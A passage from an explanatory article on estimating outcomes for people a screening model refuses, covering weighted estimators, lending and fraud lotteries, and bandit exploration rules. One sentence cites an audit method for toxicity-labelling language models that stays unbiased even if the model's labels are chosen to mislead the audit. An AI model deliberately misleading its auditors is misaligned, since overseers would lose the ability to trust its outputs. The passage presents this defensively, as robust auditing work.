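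The statistician Debabrata Basu made the same point with a humorous story, reproduced in *The Circus Example*. A circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing one. A statistician insists on choosing the elephant at random, and gives a 99% chance to Sambo, a typical animal, and 1 in 4,900 to each of the others. If Sambo is chosen, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the whole herd is 100/99 of Sambo's weight. If the big elephant Jumbo is chosen, it is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is unbiased, but every estimate it can produce is far too low or far too high. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) revisits the paradox and discusses remedies such as binning units and smoothing the estimates across bins.

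Manapat (2018), in the talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, explains that the payments company Stripe lets through a small random share of the card payments that its fraud model would block. Payments with the highest risk scores might get through only once in 10,000 times. When Stripe first charted the model's accuracy over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates jumped because a single payment with a weight of 10,000 was entering or leaving the window. An institution can avoid this by setting a minimum selection probability. Analysts can also cap the weights afterwards, which steadies the estimate but makes it slightly biased.

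### Normalised weights and doubly robust estimates

Some of the error in the plain estimate comes from the number of people the lottery happens to pick. If it picks 330 people from group B instead of 300, weighting by ten treats the group as if it had 3,300 members, and the estimated number of defaults rises with it. Normalised weights correct for this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by N:

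μ̂ = Σ (DᵢYᵢ/πᵢ) / Σ (Dᵢ/πᵢ)

This is called the Hájek estimator. It has a small bias, which shrinks as the sample grows, and in the example it lowers the standard error from 0.99 to 0.89 points. Normalising the weights does not always help. In a simulation in Statistics Canada's *Weights and Horvitz-Thompson*, the average error on one population was 4.6 with plain weights and 5.1 with normalised weights, but on another it was 9.0 with plain weights and 5.1 with normalised weights. Plain weights do best when the selection probabilities are roughly proportional to the outcomes, because the ratio Yᵢ/πᵢ then hardly varies from person to person.

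The lender can go further and normalise within each group. It takes the default rate among the lottery borrowers in B, multiplies it by 3,000, does the same for C, and adds group A's 300 defaults. The standard error falls to 0.81 points, because the estimate no longer depends on how many people the lottery picked from each group.

With many features there are too many kinds of applicant to treat each as a group. The lender can use a model f(X) that predicts each person's outcome, and then correct the predictions with the lottery:

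μ̂ = (1/N) Σ [ f(Xᵢ) + (Dᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)) ]

The doubly robust estimator combines a prediction for everyone with a weighted correction for the model's error for each person who got a loan. It needs either accurate predictions or accurate probabilities. The probabilities in a lottery are always accurate, so bad predictions only make the estimate less precise. The only requirement is that analysts don't fit the model to the same outcomes they use to correct it, which they can ensure by splitting the data.

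The straight-line model predicted default rates of 11% for group B and 15% for group C, and on its own it gave an overall estimate of 7.8%, or 780 defaults. It predicted 33 defaults among the 300 lottery loans to B, but the lender saw 60. It predicted 15 among the 100 loans to C, but the lender saw 50. Multiplying these differences by their weight of 10 gives corrections of 270 and 350 defaults, which bring the total to 1,400.

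| Method | Average estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate among the 6,400 loans | 6.4% | biased |
| Straight-line predictions alone | 7.8% | biased |
| Plain weights | 14% | 0.99 |
| Normalised weights | 14% | 0.89 |
| Doubly robust, with the straight-line predictions | 14% | 0.89 |
| Separate estimate within each group | 14% | 0.81 |

A doubly robust estimate with perfect group predictions would match the last row. The doubly robust method that did badly on Monedo's data had no outcomes from refused applicants to correct its predictions, and a lottery supplies those outcomes. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, use known sampling probabilities to check language models that label online comments as toxic. They prove that their corrected estimate stays unbiased even if the model's labels are chosen to mislead the audit, with access to the correct answers.

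### Where to put the randomness

The simplest design is a uniform random slice, like the lender's 10% lottery, which gives everyone the scorecard would refuse the same small chance of a loan. It doesn't depend on the scorecard being accurate, and it produces estimates for the whole population. A stratified sample does the same but fixes the numbers, say at exactly 300 people from B and 100 from C. With independent draws, the number of extra loans has a standard deviation of 19, so the lender can't be sure what it will spend. Stratifying removes that uncertainty and gives plain weights the same precision as separate estimates within each group. It is easiest when applicants arrive in batches, and a lender that must answer each applicant at once can only approximate it.

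In audits and searches, institutions often want the probability of selection to rise with predicted risk, so that they still catch offenders while they learn. In *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) observe that insurers usually investigate the claims with the highest predicted chance of fraud and none of those with the lowest. They propose drawing claims at random with probabilities proportional to predicted fraud. In their simulations, models trained on claims selected by the usual rule could fail to learn the true pattern of fraud, while models trained on the randomly drawn claims appeared to learn it.

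To illustrate the trade-offs of such a rule, suppose an insurer has 10,000 low-risk claims, of which 1% are fraudulent, and 1,000 high-risk claims, of which 25% are fraudulent. There are 350 fraudulent claims in total, and the insurer has the budget to investigate 1,000 claims.

| Rule | Chance for a low-risk claim | Chance for a high-risk claim | Frauds found | Standard error of the estimated total |
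|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk only | 0% | 100% | 250 | no estimate |
| Uniform | 9.1% | 9.1% | 32 | 59 |
| Proportional to risk | 2.9% | 71.4% | 181 | 59 |
| Proportional to the square root of risk | 6.7% | 33.3% | 90 | 44 |

Choosing in proportion to risk gives the same precision as choosing uniformly, and the insurer finds almost six times as many frauds. With plain weights, the precision is the same whenever the risk predictions are right. If they are wrong and 3% of the low-risk claims are fraudulent, the standard error is 101 under the proportional rule and 74 under the uniform one, because each low-risk fraud the insurer finds under the proportional rule has a weight of 35. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) gives a method for choosing probabilities that keeps the estimate at least as precise as under either the proposed rule or uniform selection.

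For a lender, or a payments company that lets suspicious payments through, the expensive cases are instead the risky ones it accepts. Stripe first let through 5% of the payments it would have blocked. It then lowered the probability of letting a payment through as the risk score rose, so that many payments just above the blocking threshold went through and almost none with the highest scores did. Manapat reasons that the model is least certain near the threshold, so letting payments through there gives the most information for a limited budget of deliberate losses.

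A more restrictive design, called a tie-breaker design, randomises only near the cut-off. People well above the cut-off are always selected, people well below it never are, and a lottery decides the cases in between. *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (Karlan and Zinman, 2011) used this design with First Macro Bank, which makes small business loans around Manila. The bank's software scored applicants from 0 to 100, rejected everyone below 31 and approved everyone above 59. It approved applicants scoring 31 to 45 with a probability of 60%, and those scoring 46 to 59 with a probability of 85%. Of the 2,158 applicants, 1,601 had scores in the randomised range.

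This design can estimate outcomes only for people inside the window. If the lender in the example randomises only group B, the next group below its cut-off, it pays 2,400 instead of 6,650. It learns B's default rate but not C's, so it can decide whether to move the cut-off down one step but cannot estimate the default rate of all applicants.

Most research on tie-breaker designs concerns benefits such as scholarships, for which researchers can see everyone's later results. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) summarises earlier work by Owen and Varian, who found that as the window widens, precision increases steadily but the short-term benefit of treating the most promising people falls. Under the simple model in *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021), this loss grows with the square of the window's width, so doubling the width quadruples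 the loss. Decisions outside the window aren't random, so researchers need a model to draw conclusions about people there. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018), for example, uses two straight regression lines. The straight-line model's 15% prediction for group C relied on the same kind of extrapolation.

### The cheapest probabilities

The best odds for a given budget follow from a short calculation. Let group g have N_g members, a selection probability π_g, a cost c_g per selection and an outcome variability v_g. The part of the variance that the lender can influence is proportional to Σ N_g v_g / π_g, and the expected cost is Σ N_g c_g π_g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

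(Σ N_g v_g / π_g) × (Σ N_g c_g π_g) ≥ (Σ N_g √(v_g c_g))²

The right-hand side does not depend on the probabilities. The two sides are equal only when v_g/π_g is proportional to c_g π_g. So for a fixed budget, the most precise estimate comes from setting

π_g proportional to √(v_g / c_g)

and cutting any value above 1 back to 1. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (2026) uses the same argument for the case of equal costs. Yue and Vance derive the version with costs, and *Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments* (2021) connects it to the classical theory of how to allocate a survey sample.

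The relevant measure of variability depends on the estimator. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) shows that with plain weights, it is the variance of the outcome plus the square of its mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, that sum equals the default rate p. If the lender estimates each group separately, the measure is the variance alone, p(1 − p). For a doubly robust estimate, it is the average squared error of the predictions, so the lender should select most heavily where its model is least accurate.

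With plain weights, √(0.20/8) is 0.158 for group B and √(0.50/42.50) is 0.108 for group C. Scaling both to the budget of 6,650 gives probabilities of 12.5% for B and 8.6% for C. The standard error falls from 0.99 to 0.98 points, a reduction of about 2%. If the lender estimates each group separately, the best probabilities are 14.1% and 7.7%, and the reduction is about 5%. The gains are small because outcomes vary more in group C but each loan there costs over five times as much, and these effects roughly cancel out. A flat 10% is close to the best choice and is easier to explain and check.

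The rule matters more when selections cost the same and risks differ widely. In the insurer's case, taking the square root of risk cut the standard error by a quarter compared with either of the simpler rules. But the rule requires knowing the risks beforehand, and institutions usually randomise to learn them. *Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments* suggests estimating the variability from a pilot study or older data. If variability is the same in every group, only the costs matter, which the institution normally knows.

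### Training a model and testing policies that nobody has tried

The same lottery data can train a model of each borrower's outcome probability. The model learns mostly from group A unless the analyst weights each borrower's training error by one over their selection probability. When Stripe let through 5% of the payments it would otherwise have blocked, it gave each of them a weight of 20 in training. Weights matter less if the model is flexible enough to fit every group, since a borrower's features then account for the lottery odds. They matter most for simple models, which have to trade off accuracy in one group against accuracy in another.

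Weighting the data also makes training unstable when some probabilities are small. Rateike, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Throw It Away!*, criticise the method of Kilbertus and colleagues for this instability. That method repeatedly retrains its policy on weighted data, and the same person could get very different decisions depending on the random starting point or when training stops. Rateike and colleagues propose also learning from the features of people who were refused, which reduces the need for weights. In their experiments, this made training more stable and the policies fairer and more profitable.

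The lender also needs to know whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 12% of the people to whom it gives a 12% risk default. Suppose it gives that figure to 500 applicants from A, who default at 8%, and 500 from B, who default at 16%. The model is perfectly calibrated for the 1,000 people as a whole. But the lender has made loans to all 500 from A, with 40 defaults, and to only 50 from B, with 8 defaults, so the raw rate is 48 in 550, or 8.7%, and the model seems to exaggerate the risk. With weights, the rate is (40 + 80)/1,000 = 12%. The same comparison within each group shows that the model overestimates the risk for A and underestimates it for B.

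The most valuable use of the data may be to test policies that nobody has ever put into practice. If r is the profit on a loan and ν(x) is the probability that the new policy would approve someone with features x, the estimated profit per applicant is

(1/N) Σ Dᵢ rᵢ ν(xᵢ) / πᵢ

To estimate the result of lending to all of A and B, the lender multiplies the 2,400 loss on the 300 lottery loans to B by ten and subtracts it from the profit on group A. The estimate is 31,500, compared with 55,500 under the present policy. Suppose the lender then considers lending only to the 900 people in group B who have kept the same job for five years. The lottery included 90 of them, and 9 defaulted. Those 90 loans made a profit of 315, so the policy would earn an estimated 3,150. The standard error is about 3,100, however, so the lender can't yet tell this policy from one that earns nothing.

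Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, compare this approach with ordinary A/B testing, in which each new policy needs its own share of live cases. The data needed for A/B tests grows in proportion to the number of policies, whereas the error with weighted lottery data grows only with the logarithm of that number. They cite a calculation that a billion policies would need no more data than 21 A/B tests. Their error bound also depends on the smallest selection probability, and halving it doubles the data needed for the same precision. With so many candidates, the policy that looks best has usually also benefited from chance, so the lender should confirm its profit on cases not used in the search.

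Manapat uses invented figures to show how the method measures recall, the share of all fraud that a model blocks. A model scores a million payments and marks 100,000 for blocking. The company lets a random 5,000 of those through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent, which implies about 80,000 frauds among the 100,000. Another 10,000 frauds come from payments that the model judged safe, so the model catches 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The company can use the same records to estimate the effect of a higher blocking threshold without changing the threshold.

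### What goes wrong in practice

Staff can overrule the lottery. Suppose it picks 300 people from group B and the loan officer vetoes half of the 250 who did not impress her at interview. The lender makes 175 loans, with about 33 defaults, and plain weighting puts the group's default rate at 11%. Dividing by the number of loans made gives 19%, which is better but still too low, and the error would be larger if she had vetoed more people. Agarwal and colleagues encountered a version of this problem on the news site MSN, where editors sometimes fix a story in place and a typical system records only what the editors chose. They recommend recording the features, the action and its probability at the moment of the decision, and adding the outcome later. If each veto is also recorded separately, an analyst can at least see how many cases are missing and calculate bounds on the default rate.

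People selected by the lottery may also turn down the offer. Of the 1,272 marginal applicants whom First Macro Bank's software assigned to approval, 351 never got a loan, some because checks turned up discrepancies and others because they withdrew. Five of the 329 assigned to rejection got a loan anyway. Karlan and Zinman compared people by their original random assignment, which measures the effect of approving someone under the bank's normal procedures. A lender can similarly estimate the default rate it would see if it offered loans to the whole group, since future applicants would presumably withdraw at about the same rate. But it can't tell how the people who withdrew would have repaid.

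Outcomes often arrive late. Stripe leaves a gap of 60 days before training or testing on recent payments, because cardholders take time to notice fraud. If 14% of one-year loans default, and half of those defaults happen after the sixth month, a lender that checks after six months will see a default rate of 7%. A lender that counts only closed loans may overestimate the rate, if it closes defaulted loans sooner than loans that borrowers repay on schedule. Agarwal and colleagues wait equally long before adding each case to the data, so that fast outcomes are not overrepresented.

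The standard error formula also assumes independent draws. A fraudster may try one stolen card ten times in a row, so Manapat advises randomising the whole payment session and letting through all the attempts or none. A lender that receives several applications from one household should draw once for the household. All these calculations also assume the lender set its probabilities in advance. If it changes them in response to earlier outcomes, simple averages can be biased again.

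Finally, rare outcomes require large samples. Estimating a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100 positive cases from a uniform lottery. At a default rate of 14%, that means about 600 loans. Stripe's *How we built it* puts payment fraud at around 1 in 1,000, so a uniform sample would need about 100,000 payments. A customs service that searches 300 travellers at random and finds nothing can conclude only that fewer than about 1% of travellers carry contraband.

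## Contextual bandits as screening policies

A lottery with fixed odds costs the lender in the example 6,650 for every 10,000 applicants, even after the lender has learned that groups B and C lose money. A contextual bandit algorithm changes the odds as outcomes come in, so the lender can spend more on learning while it knows little and less once it knows more.

The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler who faces several machines can find the best one only by playing them, and every pull on a bad machine costs money. In the contextual version, the gambler also gets some information before each pull. For a lender, the procedure is a loop:

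1. An applicant arrives, and the lender records the features on the form.
2. The algorithm uses all the outcomes so far to choose an action, or a probability for each action.
3. The lender carries out the action and later observes its result, but not what the other action would have led to.
4. The lender adds the result to its data and updates its estimates.

Exploitation means selecting the people who look best on current estimates, and exploration means selecting people to learn more. In practice, updates to the estimates lag behind decisions, because a lender decides on thousands of applications before its first one-year loan falls due.

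### One action reveals nothing

In most uses of bandits, every action reveals something. For example, a news site that shows a reader one of ten headlines learns whether the reader clicks on it. But a lender that refuses an applicant doesn't learn whether the applicant would have repaid. Theorists call this problem apple tasting, after a 2000 paper by Helmbold, Littlestone and Long. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes it as a game in which a player either sends each apple to market or discards it, and tastes only the apples he discards. Other researchers call it one-sided feedback, and *Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls it the bank loan problem.

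Unlike the news site, the lender already knows that a refusal earns nothing, so it has to estimate only the result of approving. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore treat lending as a bandit with two actions, in which approval earns 1 if the applicant repays and loses 1 otherwise, and refusal earns 0.

### Regret

Regret measures how much worse a sequence of decisions does than the best policy would have done. If v(x) is the expected profit from lending to someone with features x, and aₜ is 1 if the lender approves applicant t and 0 if not, the regret after T applicants is

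R(T) = Σ [ max(0, v(xₜ)) − aₜ v(xₜ) ]

Approving someone from group B adds 8 to the regret. Refusing someone from group A adds 9.25. Refusing someone from group B adds nothing, unless B's true default rate is 10%, in which case it adds 3.50.

A fixed lottery has linear regret, which means that its regret grows in proportion to the number of applicants. *Apple Tasting* (2023) counts a problem as learnable under one-sided feedback if some algorithm's expected regret grows more slowly than that, so that the average regret per applicant shrinks towards zero. According to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the best achievable worst-case regret under one-sided feedback grows with the square root of the number of applicants, which puts the problem in the class that theorists call "easy". Suppose a rule costs the lender 6,650 over the first 10,000 applicants. After a million applicants, the total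 would be 665,000 with linear regret and 66,500 with square-root regret.

### Four rules for exploring

Suppose the lender has two groups of applicants, each with an estimated repayment rate of 85%. One estimate comes from 340 repayments on 400 loans and the other from 17 repayments on 20. The lender needs a repayment rate of 87% to break even, so a greedy lender, one that always acts on its current estimates, refuses both groups.

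**ε-greedy** picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise follows the current estimates. The textbook version wastes money in screening because it also refuses some applicants who look safe. With ε at 10% and a fair coin for the random choice, the lender in the original example would turn away 300 applicants from group A and forgo 2,775 without learning anything. The lender should randomise only among the people it would otherwise refuse, which gives the same 10% lottery as before.

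The lender can also reduce ε over time. If it uses 10% for the first batch of 10,000 applicants, 5% for the second, 3.3% for the third and so on, ten batches cost about 19,500 instead of 66,500. But by the tenth batch, the selection probability is 1%, so each outcome has a weight of 100 in a weighted estimate.

**Upper confidence bounds** add a bonus for uncertainty to each estimate. With a bonus of one standard error, the first group's estimate becomes 85% + √(0.85 × 0.15 / 400) = 86.8%, just below break-even, so the lender refuses that group. The second group's becomes 85% + √(0.85 × 0.15 / 20) = 93%, so the lender approves it. If the second group keeps repaying at 85%, the bonus shrinks until the lender stops after about 333 loans, having lost about 700 on the extra loans. If the group's true rate is 90%, the lender will probably discover that and keep lending. Standard versions let the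 bonus grow slowly with the number of applicants, so a refused group eventually gets another trial.

**Thompson sampling** represents uncertainty about the repayment rate as a probability distribution. For each applicant, the lender draws one rate from the distribution and approves the loan if that rate is above 87%. If the lender initially treated all rates as equally likely, the chance of approval is about 11% for the first group and 29% for the second. Both chances fall towards zero if the observed repayment rate stays near 85% as more loans are made.

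**Inverse gap weighting** lowers an applicant's chance of approval as the lender's predicted loss rises. If the predicted loss on a loan is Δ, the lender approves it with probability 1/(2 + γΔ), raising γ as its predictions improve. With γ = 1, an applicant from group B (Δ = 8) has a 10% chance of a loan and one from group C (Δ = 42.50) has a 2.2% chance. The expected loss per applicant is Δ/(2 + γΔ), which is less than 1/γ however large Δ is. For group C it is just under 1, compared with 4.25 under a flat 10% lottery.

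| Rule | Chance of approval, 340 of 400 repaid | Chance of approval, 17 of 20 repaid |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
| ε-greedy, only for people otherwise refused (10%) | 10% | 10% |
| Upper confidence bound (one standard error) | 0% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 11% | 29% |
| Inverse gap weighting (γ = 1) | 24% | 24% |

Upper confidence bounds and Thompson sampling explore mostly in the group the lender knows least about. ε-greedy and inverse gap weighting treat the two groups alike, because both groups have the same estimated repayment rate.

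### Exploring without chance

Upper confidence bound algorithms explore without randomness. At any moment, a lender using one approves either all applicants with the same features or none of them, so every selection probability is 0 or 1 and weighting cannot correct for the refusals. To estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, the lender could reuse outcomes from an earlier period when it approved people with the same features, but only by assuming that applicants have not changed since.

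The lender can still learn to decide well without randomising. *Apple Tasting Revisited* cites a proof that an algorithm based on upper confidence bounds achieves the square-root rate. Nearly all earlier algorithms for apple tasting were randomised, and nobody knew whether they had to be. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of decision rules that is learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every outcome, is also learnable by a deterministic algorithm that sees outcomes only for the cases it accepts. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) extends the theory to learners that choose the order in which they take cases from a pool, as an insurer with a backlog of claims could.

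A lender that wants both good decisions and unbiased estimates can use upper confidence bounds and add a small lottery for the applicants this rule refuses. In the original example, a 2% lottery for groups B and C would cost 1,330 per 10,000 applicants and let the lender estimate the overall default rate with a standard error of 2.3 percentage points.

The other three rules do produce selection probabilities between 0 and 1, but the lender has to record them at the time. Thompson sampling makes selections without calculating these probabilities, so the lender must calculate them separately, usually by repeating the draw many times. Even with good records, simple averages of the data are biased because the probabilities depend on earlier outcomes.

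### When a greedy rule is enough

Suppose a greedy lender makes 20 trial loans to a new group whose true repayment rate is 90%, so that each loan would earn 3.50 on average. There is a 32% chance that 17 or fewer repay. The lender's estimate is then 85% or lower, so it stops lending and never finds out it was wrong. A lender that adds one standard error to the estimate stops after the trial only if 15 or fewer repay, which has a 4% chance.

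Lending to a bad group is a mistake that corrects itself, because the lender keeps seeing whether borrowers repay. If the group's true repayment rate is 80%, there is a 21% chance that at least 18 of the 20 borrowers repay and the greedy lender carries on. With the bonus, the chance of carrying on rises to 63%, and the lender loses 8 on average on each further loan until it stops. In exchange, the bonus lowers the risk of refusing a good group for ever.

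A greedy rule can still learn everything it needs if applicants vary enough. *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (2017) studies this condition, which it calls covariate diversity. Suppose profit is a linear function of income and years in the same job, with an unknown coefficient for each. If the approved applicants include many combinations of the two, the lender can estimate both coefficients from its approved loans and predict the results for people it refuses. The paper proves that with two actions and a linear formula, the greedy rule is asymptotically optimal when diversity holds. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that under similar conditions the greedy rule nearly matches the best regret rate any algorithm can achieve on the same problem.

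Both results require the formula to be right and the data on approved people to be informative about refused ones. The original example doesn't meet the second condition, because each of its three groups has its own repayment rate and no formula links them. Diversity can also fail if the initial estimates are so pessimistic that the lender approves nobody, because it then gets no data to correct them.

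*Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* proposes a compromise, Greedy-First. The lender starts with the greedy rule, regularly tests whether the incoming data are informative enough, and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if they are not. This achieves the best possible rate of regret without assuming diversity. In the paper's experiments, the plain greedy rule beat standard bandit algorithms when diversity held, and Greedy-First beat them even without diversity.

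### Why fixed cut-offs learn badly

Kilbertus and colleagues attribute the self-confirming loop partly to how models learn. Many learning algorithms, including gradient-boosted trees, change their decisions only when they make errors on the training data. If the lender starts with too strict a cut-off and its model makes no errors on the applicants it approves, retraining does not move the cut-off.

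The researchers illustrate a related problem with data on credit scores from the American company FICO. A hypothetical new bank breaks even if 70% of its borrowers repay. It lends to everyone above some initial score, fits a logistic regression to the repayments, and then approves people whose predicted chance of repaying is above 70%. For each initial cut-off between 500 and 800, the researchers drew 10,000 scores and tested the resulting policy on a million new ones. If the initial cut-off was 650 or higher, the policy's decisions were essentially useless, however much data the bank collected. More lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions.

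Their solution is an exploring policy, meaning one that satisfies overlap. They prove that a lender using one can weight its data to learn a policy as close as it likes to the best one. The proof uses a policy that approves everyone the best policy would approve, and approves everyone else with probability 1/n, where the lender can make n as large as it wants. Overlap doesn't strictly require randomness. Approving every hundredth applicant the model rejects would also work, although applicants or staff who knew the pattern could exploit it.

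Kilbertus and colleagues tested two kinds of exploring policy. The logistic policy approves an applicant with score s with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), so scores of 2, 0 and −2 give 88%, 50% and 12%. It sometimes refuses people who look safe, which the researchers acknowledge is wasteful and hard to justify to the applicant. Their semi-logistic policy therefore approves everyone with a score of zero or more and uses the formula only for negative scores. With both policies, the lender uses the weighted outcomes to adjust the policy after each batch of applicants.

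In simulations with a single feature, both policies earned more than a retrained cut-off, which got stuck. In one simulation, two separate ranges of scores were profitable, and the retrained cut-off missed one of them entirely.

They also used records from Broward County, Florida, of people scored in 2013 and 2014 by COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool. The policies decided whom to release, and the outcome was re-arrest within two years. The fixed cut-off did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies had a higher cumulative result after about 100 of the 200 rounds, and they released white and non-white people at more similar rates. The researchers treated these records as ground truth, though they concede that the data probably suffer from selective labels too.

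### A cut-off that starts lenient

If a lender values future profits less than present ones, it can calculate how much exploration is worth paying for. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, solves this exactly for a group of applicants whom the lender cannot tell apart. The lender's knowledge consists of two numbers: n, the number of loans so far, and p̂, the share that borrowers repaid. It can include a starting belief by adding some imaginary loans to the record. With break-even rate c and a discount factor γ (here the value of a profit on the next applicant relative to the same profit now), the value of being in a given state is

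V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ [ p̂ V(n+1, (np̂+1)/(n+1)) + (1−p̂) V(n+1, np̂/(n+1)) ], 0 }

The first part, p̂ − c, is the expected profit on the next loan. The bracket is the value of what the lender will know after the borrower repays or defaults. The zero is the value of stopping, so the lender should lend whenever lending is worth more than zero.

Suppose the lender has made 7 loans to a group, borrowers have repaid 6 of them, and the discount factor is 0.99. The estimated repayment rate is 85.7%, so the lender expects to lose 1.43 on the next loan. But if that borrower repays, the estimated rate rises to 7 in 8, or 87.5%, and each further loan has an expected profit of 0.625. Lending to the group indefinitely would then be worth 0.625/(1 − 0.99) = 62.50. Multiplying this by the discount factor and the 85.7% chance of repayment gives 53, far more than the expected loss of 1.43, so the lender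 should make the loan.

If the record is instead 600 repayments on 700 loans, the estimated rate is the same, but one more repayment raises it only from 85.71% to 85.73%, so the lender should stop.

Wei proves that the best policy is always a cut-off that starts below the break-even rate and rises towards it as the lender collects outcomes. The policy uses no randomness, and once the lender stops lending to a group, it never resumes, because it collects no new outcomes. The lender may therefore refuse a good group permanently when the discounted gains from further testing do not justify the cost.

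If the lender doesn't discount the future and cares only about its long-run average profit, stopping is never better than continuing. Wei proves that the best policies then always keep some chance of approval, as in Kilbertus and colleagues' exploring policies. He also points out that the discounted version is unfair to later applicants, who don't get the benefit of the doubt given to earlier ones with the same features.

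*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the method to applicants with different features. If applicants fall into only a few groups, the lender runs a separate policy for each group and adjusts the discount factor to how often its members arrive. The adjustment puts rare groups at a disadvantage. With a discount factor of 0.99 per applicant, the factor between one member of group A (60% of applicants) and the next is 0.98, and for group C (10% of applicants) it is 0.91. The expected future profit after a repayment from group C is therefore lower, so the lender should stop lending to that group sooner.

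With many features, the lender replaces p̂ with a model's prediction and n with a measure of the model's confidence, found by refitting the model on random resamples of the data and seeing how much the prediction changes. Wei compared the policies with ordinary supervised learning, Kilbertus and colleagues' method and bandit algorithms, including one based on upper confidence bounds, on FICO and COMPAS data. He reports that his policies consistently achieved higher utility without tuning when there were few kinds of applicant, and were less sensitive to tuning otherwise.

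### Exploring just below the cut-off

*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) studies a cautious design in which a lender explores by approving applicants below its cut-off with probability ε, but only down to a lower limit.

The method tracks the score distributions of good and bad applicants with one reference point for each. Suppose the lender tracks the 60th percentile of bad applicants' scores and its cut-off is at their 80th percentile. It sets the lower limit at the 40th percentile, so half of the bad applicants between the limit and the cut-off should score below the reference point. If most of the defaulters it approves in that range score below the reference point, the estimate is too high, and the lender moves it down to the median it has observed. Tracking the 70th percentile would raise the lower limit to the 60th, so the lender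 would explore less far below the cut-off.

Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that never explores permanently overestimates these distributions. Exploring at every score and their bounded version of exploration both correct the estimates if the distributions have a single peak and the lender already knows everything about their shape except one parameter. This is a strong assumption, because it lets the lender draw conclusions about people it never approves.

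In simulations, exploring at every score corrected the estimates fastest and led to the fewest wrong decisions overall. When the researchers counted approving applicants far below the cut-off as a more serious error, shallower exploration did better. On the Adult data set, a standard set of census records used to predict whether someone earns over $50,000, the method reduced the errors for both racial groups. But it had only 1,080 high earners from the non-white group to learn from, and its estimate for them was still wrong when the data ran out.

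A lender may care more about its total losses than about how low the scores go. Keswani, Mehrotra and Celis (2024), in *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback*, cap the expected share of approved applicants who turn out to be bad. If the cap is α and at most a share β of ordinary approvals turn out to be bad, the lender can make up to (α − β)/(1 − α) exploratory approvals for each ordinary one. In the original example, the lender makes 6,000 loans to group A with 5% defaults, so a 10% cap would allow 333 exploratory loans to B and C. Even if all 333 borrowers defaulted, there would be 633 defaults in 6,333 loans, just under 10%. The lender draws the exploratory cases at random, and every kind of applicant has a positive chance of being chosen.

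### Optimism from invented repayments

Upper confidence bounds are hard to calculate for neural networks, which have no simple formula for the uncertainty of a prediction. Pacchiano and colleagues propose checking instead whether the model would approve an applicant if its training data already showed that applicant repaying.

The lender first trains a model on its real outcomes. It then takes a random share of the applicants the model would refuse, adds them to the data with the invented label "repaid", and trains a second model. It approves the applicants the second model accepts, and later replaces the invented labels with the real outcomes.

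The records in Wei's example show why this works. If a group has repaid 6 of 7 loans, one invented repayment raises its rate to 87.5%, above break-even, and the lender approves the applicant. If it has repaid 600 of 700, the invented repayment barely changes the rate, so the optimism fades as real data accumulate.

The researchers prove that regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of applicants, if no applicant's repayment probability is too close to break-even. They tested the method on Adult, on records of a bank's marketing campaign, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images in which they treated the digit 5 as a good applicant. Over 2,000 rounds of 32 cases, the method was competitive with a greedy rule, ε-greedy and a neural version of upper confidence bounds on all three datasets, and performed best on MNIST. It was also three to five times more likely to overturn a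 refusal for a good applicant than for a bad one. The researchers averaged each result over only five runs and assumed that outcomes arrive immediately.

*Unbiased Decisions Reduce Regret* (Gal, Singh and colleagues, 2023) reports 25 trials per method, varying how the cases were sampled. Averaged over MNIST and a credit card dataset, Pacchiano and colleagues' method only tied with the neural version of upper confidence bounds. Gal, Singh and colleagues improved it by training a second classifier to choose which refused applicants get an invented repayment, rather than choosing them at random. This classifier uses a recoded version of the features, designed so that another network can't tell approved applicants from new ones.

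On its own, this classifier selects far too many cases. On Adult, it predicted that 66% of cases were good when the true share was 24%. It found 83% of the good cases, compared with 59% for an ordinary model, but only 31% of its selections were good, compared with 78%. However, it was much better than chance at picking candidates for a second look. The combined method had lower regret than the original on all four data sets, with t-values between 4.1 and 6.9 (a value above 2 is conventionally significant). The researchers call their classifier "de-biased" because it reduces the difference between approved applicants and the rest. It doesn't provide unbiased estimates of repayment rates, and because it replaces the random picks, the lender also loses the known probabilities needed to calculate them.

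### How the methods compare on the same data

Keswani and colleagues ran several of these methods on a newer version of Adult, with about 251,000 Californians, and on the German Credit data set, which has 1,000 borrowers. They assigned revenue of 200 to each good approval and −500 to each bad one. The table shows average revenue per round in thousands and the share of approved people who turned out to be bad.

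| Method | Adult: revenue | Adult: bad share | German Credit: revenue | German Credit: bad share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random sample with all outcomes (not possible in practice) | 75.7 | 14% | 9.7 | 15% |
| Keswani and colleagues | 71.5 | 15% | 6.4 | 11% |
| Keswani and colleagues, with fairness rules | 74.1 | 15% | 8.8 | 11% |
| Retraining on approved people, no exploration | 71.1 | 14% | 8.7 | 13% |
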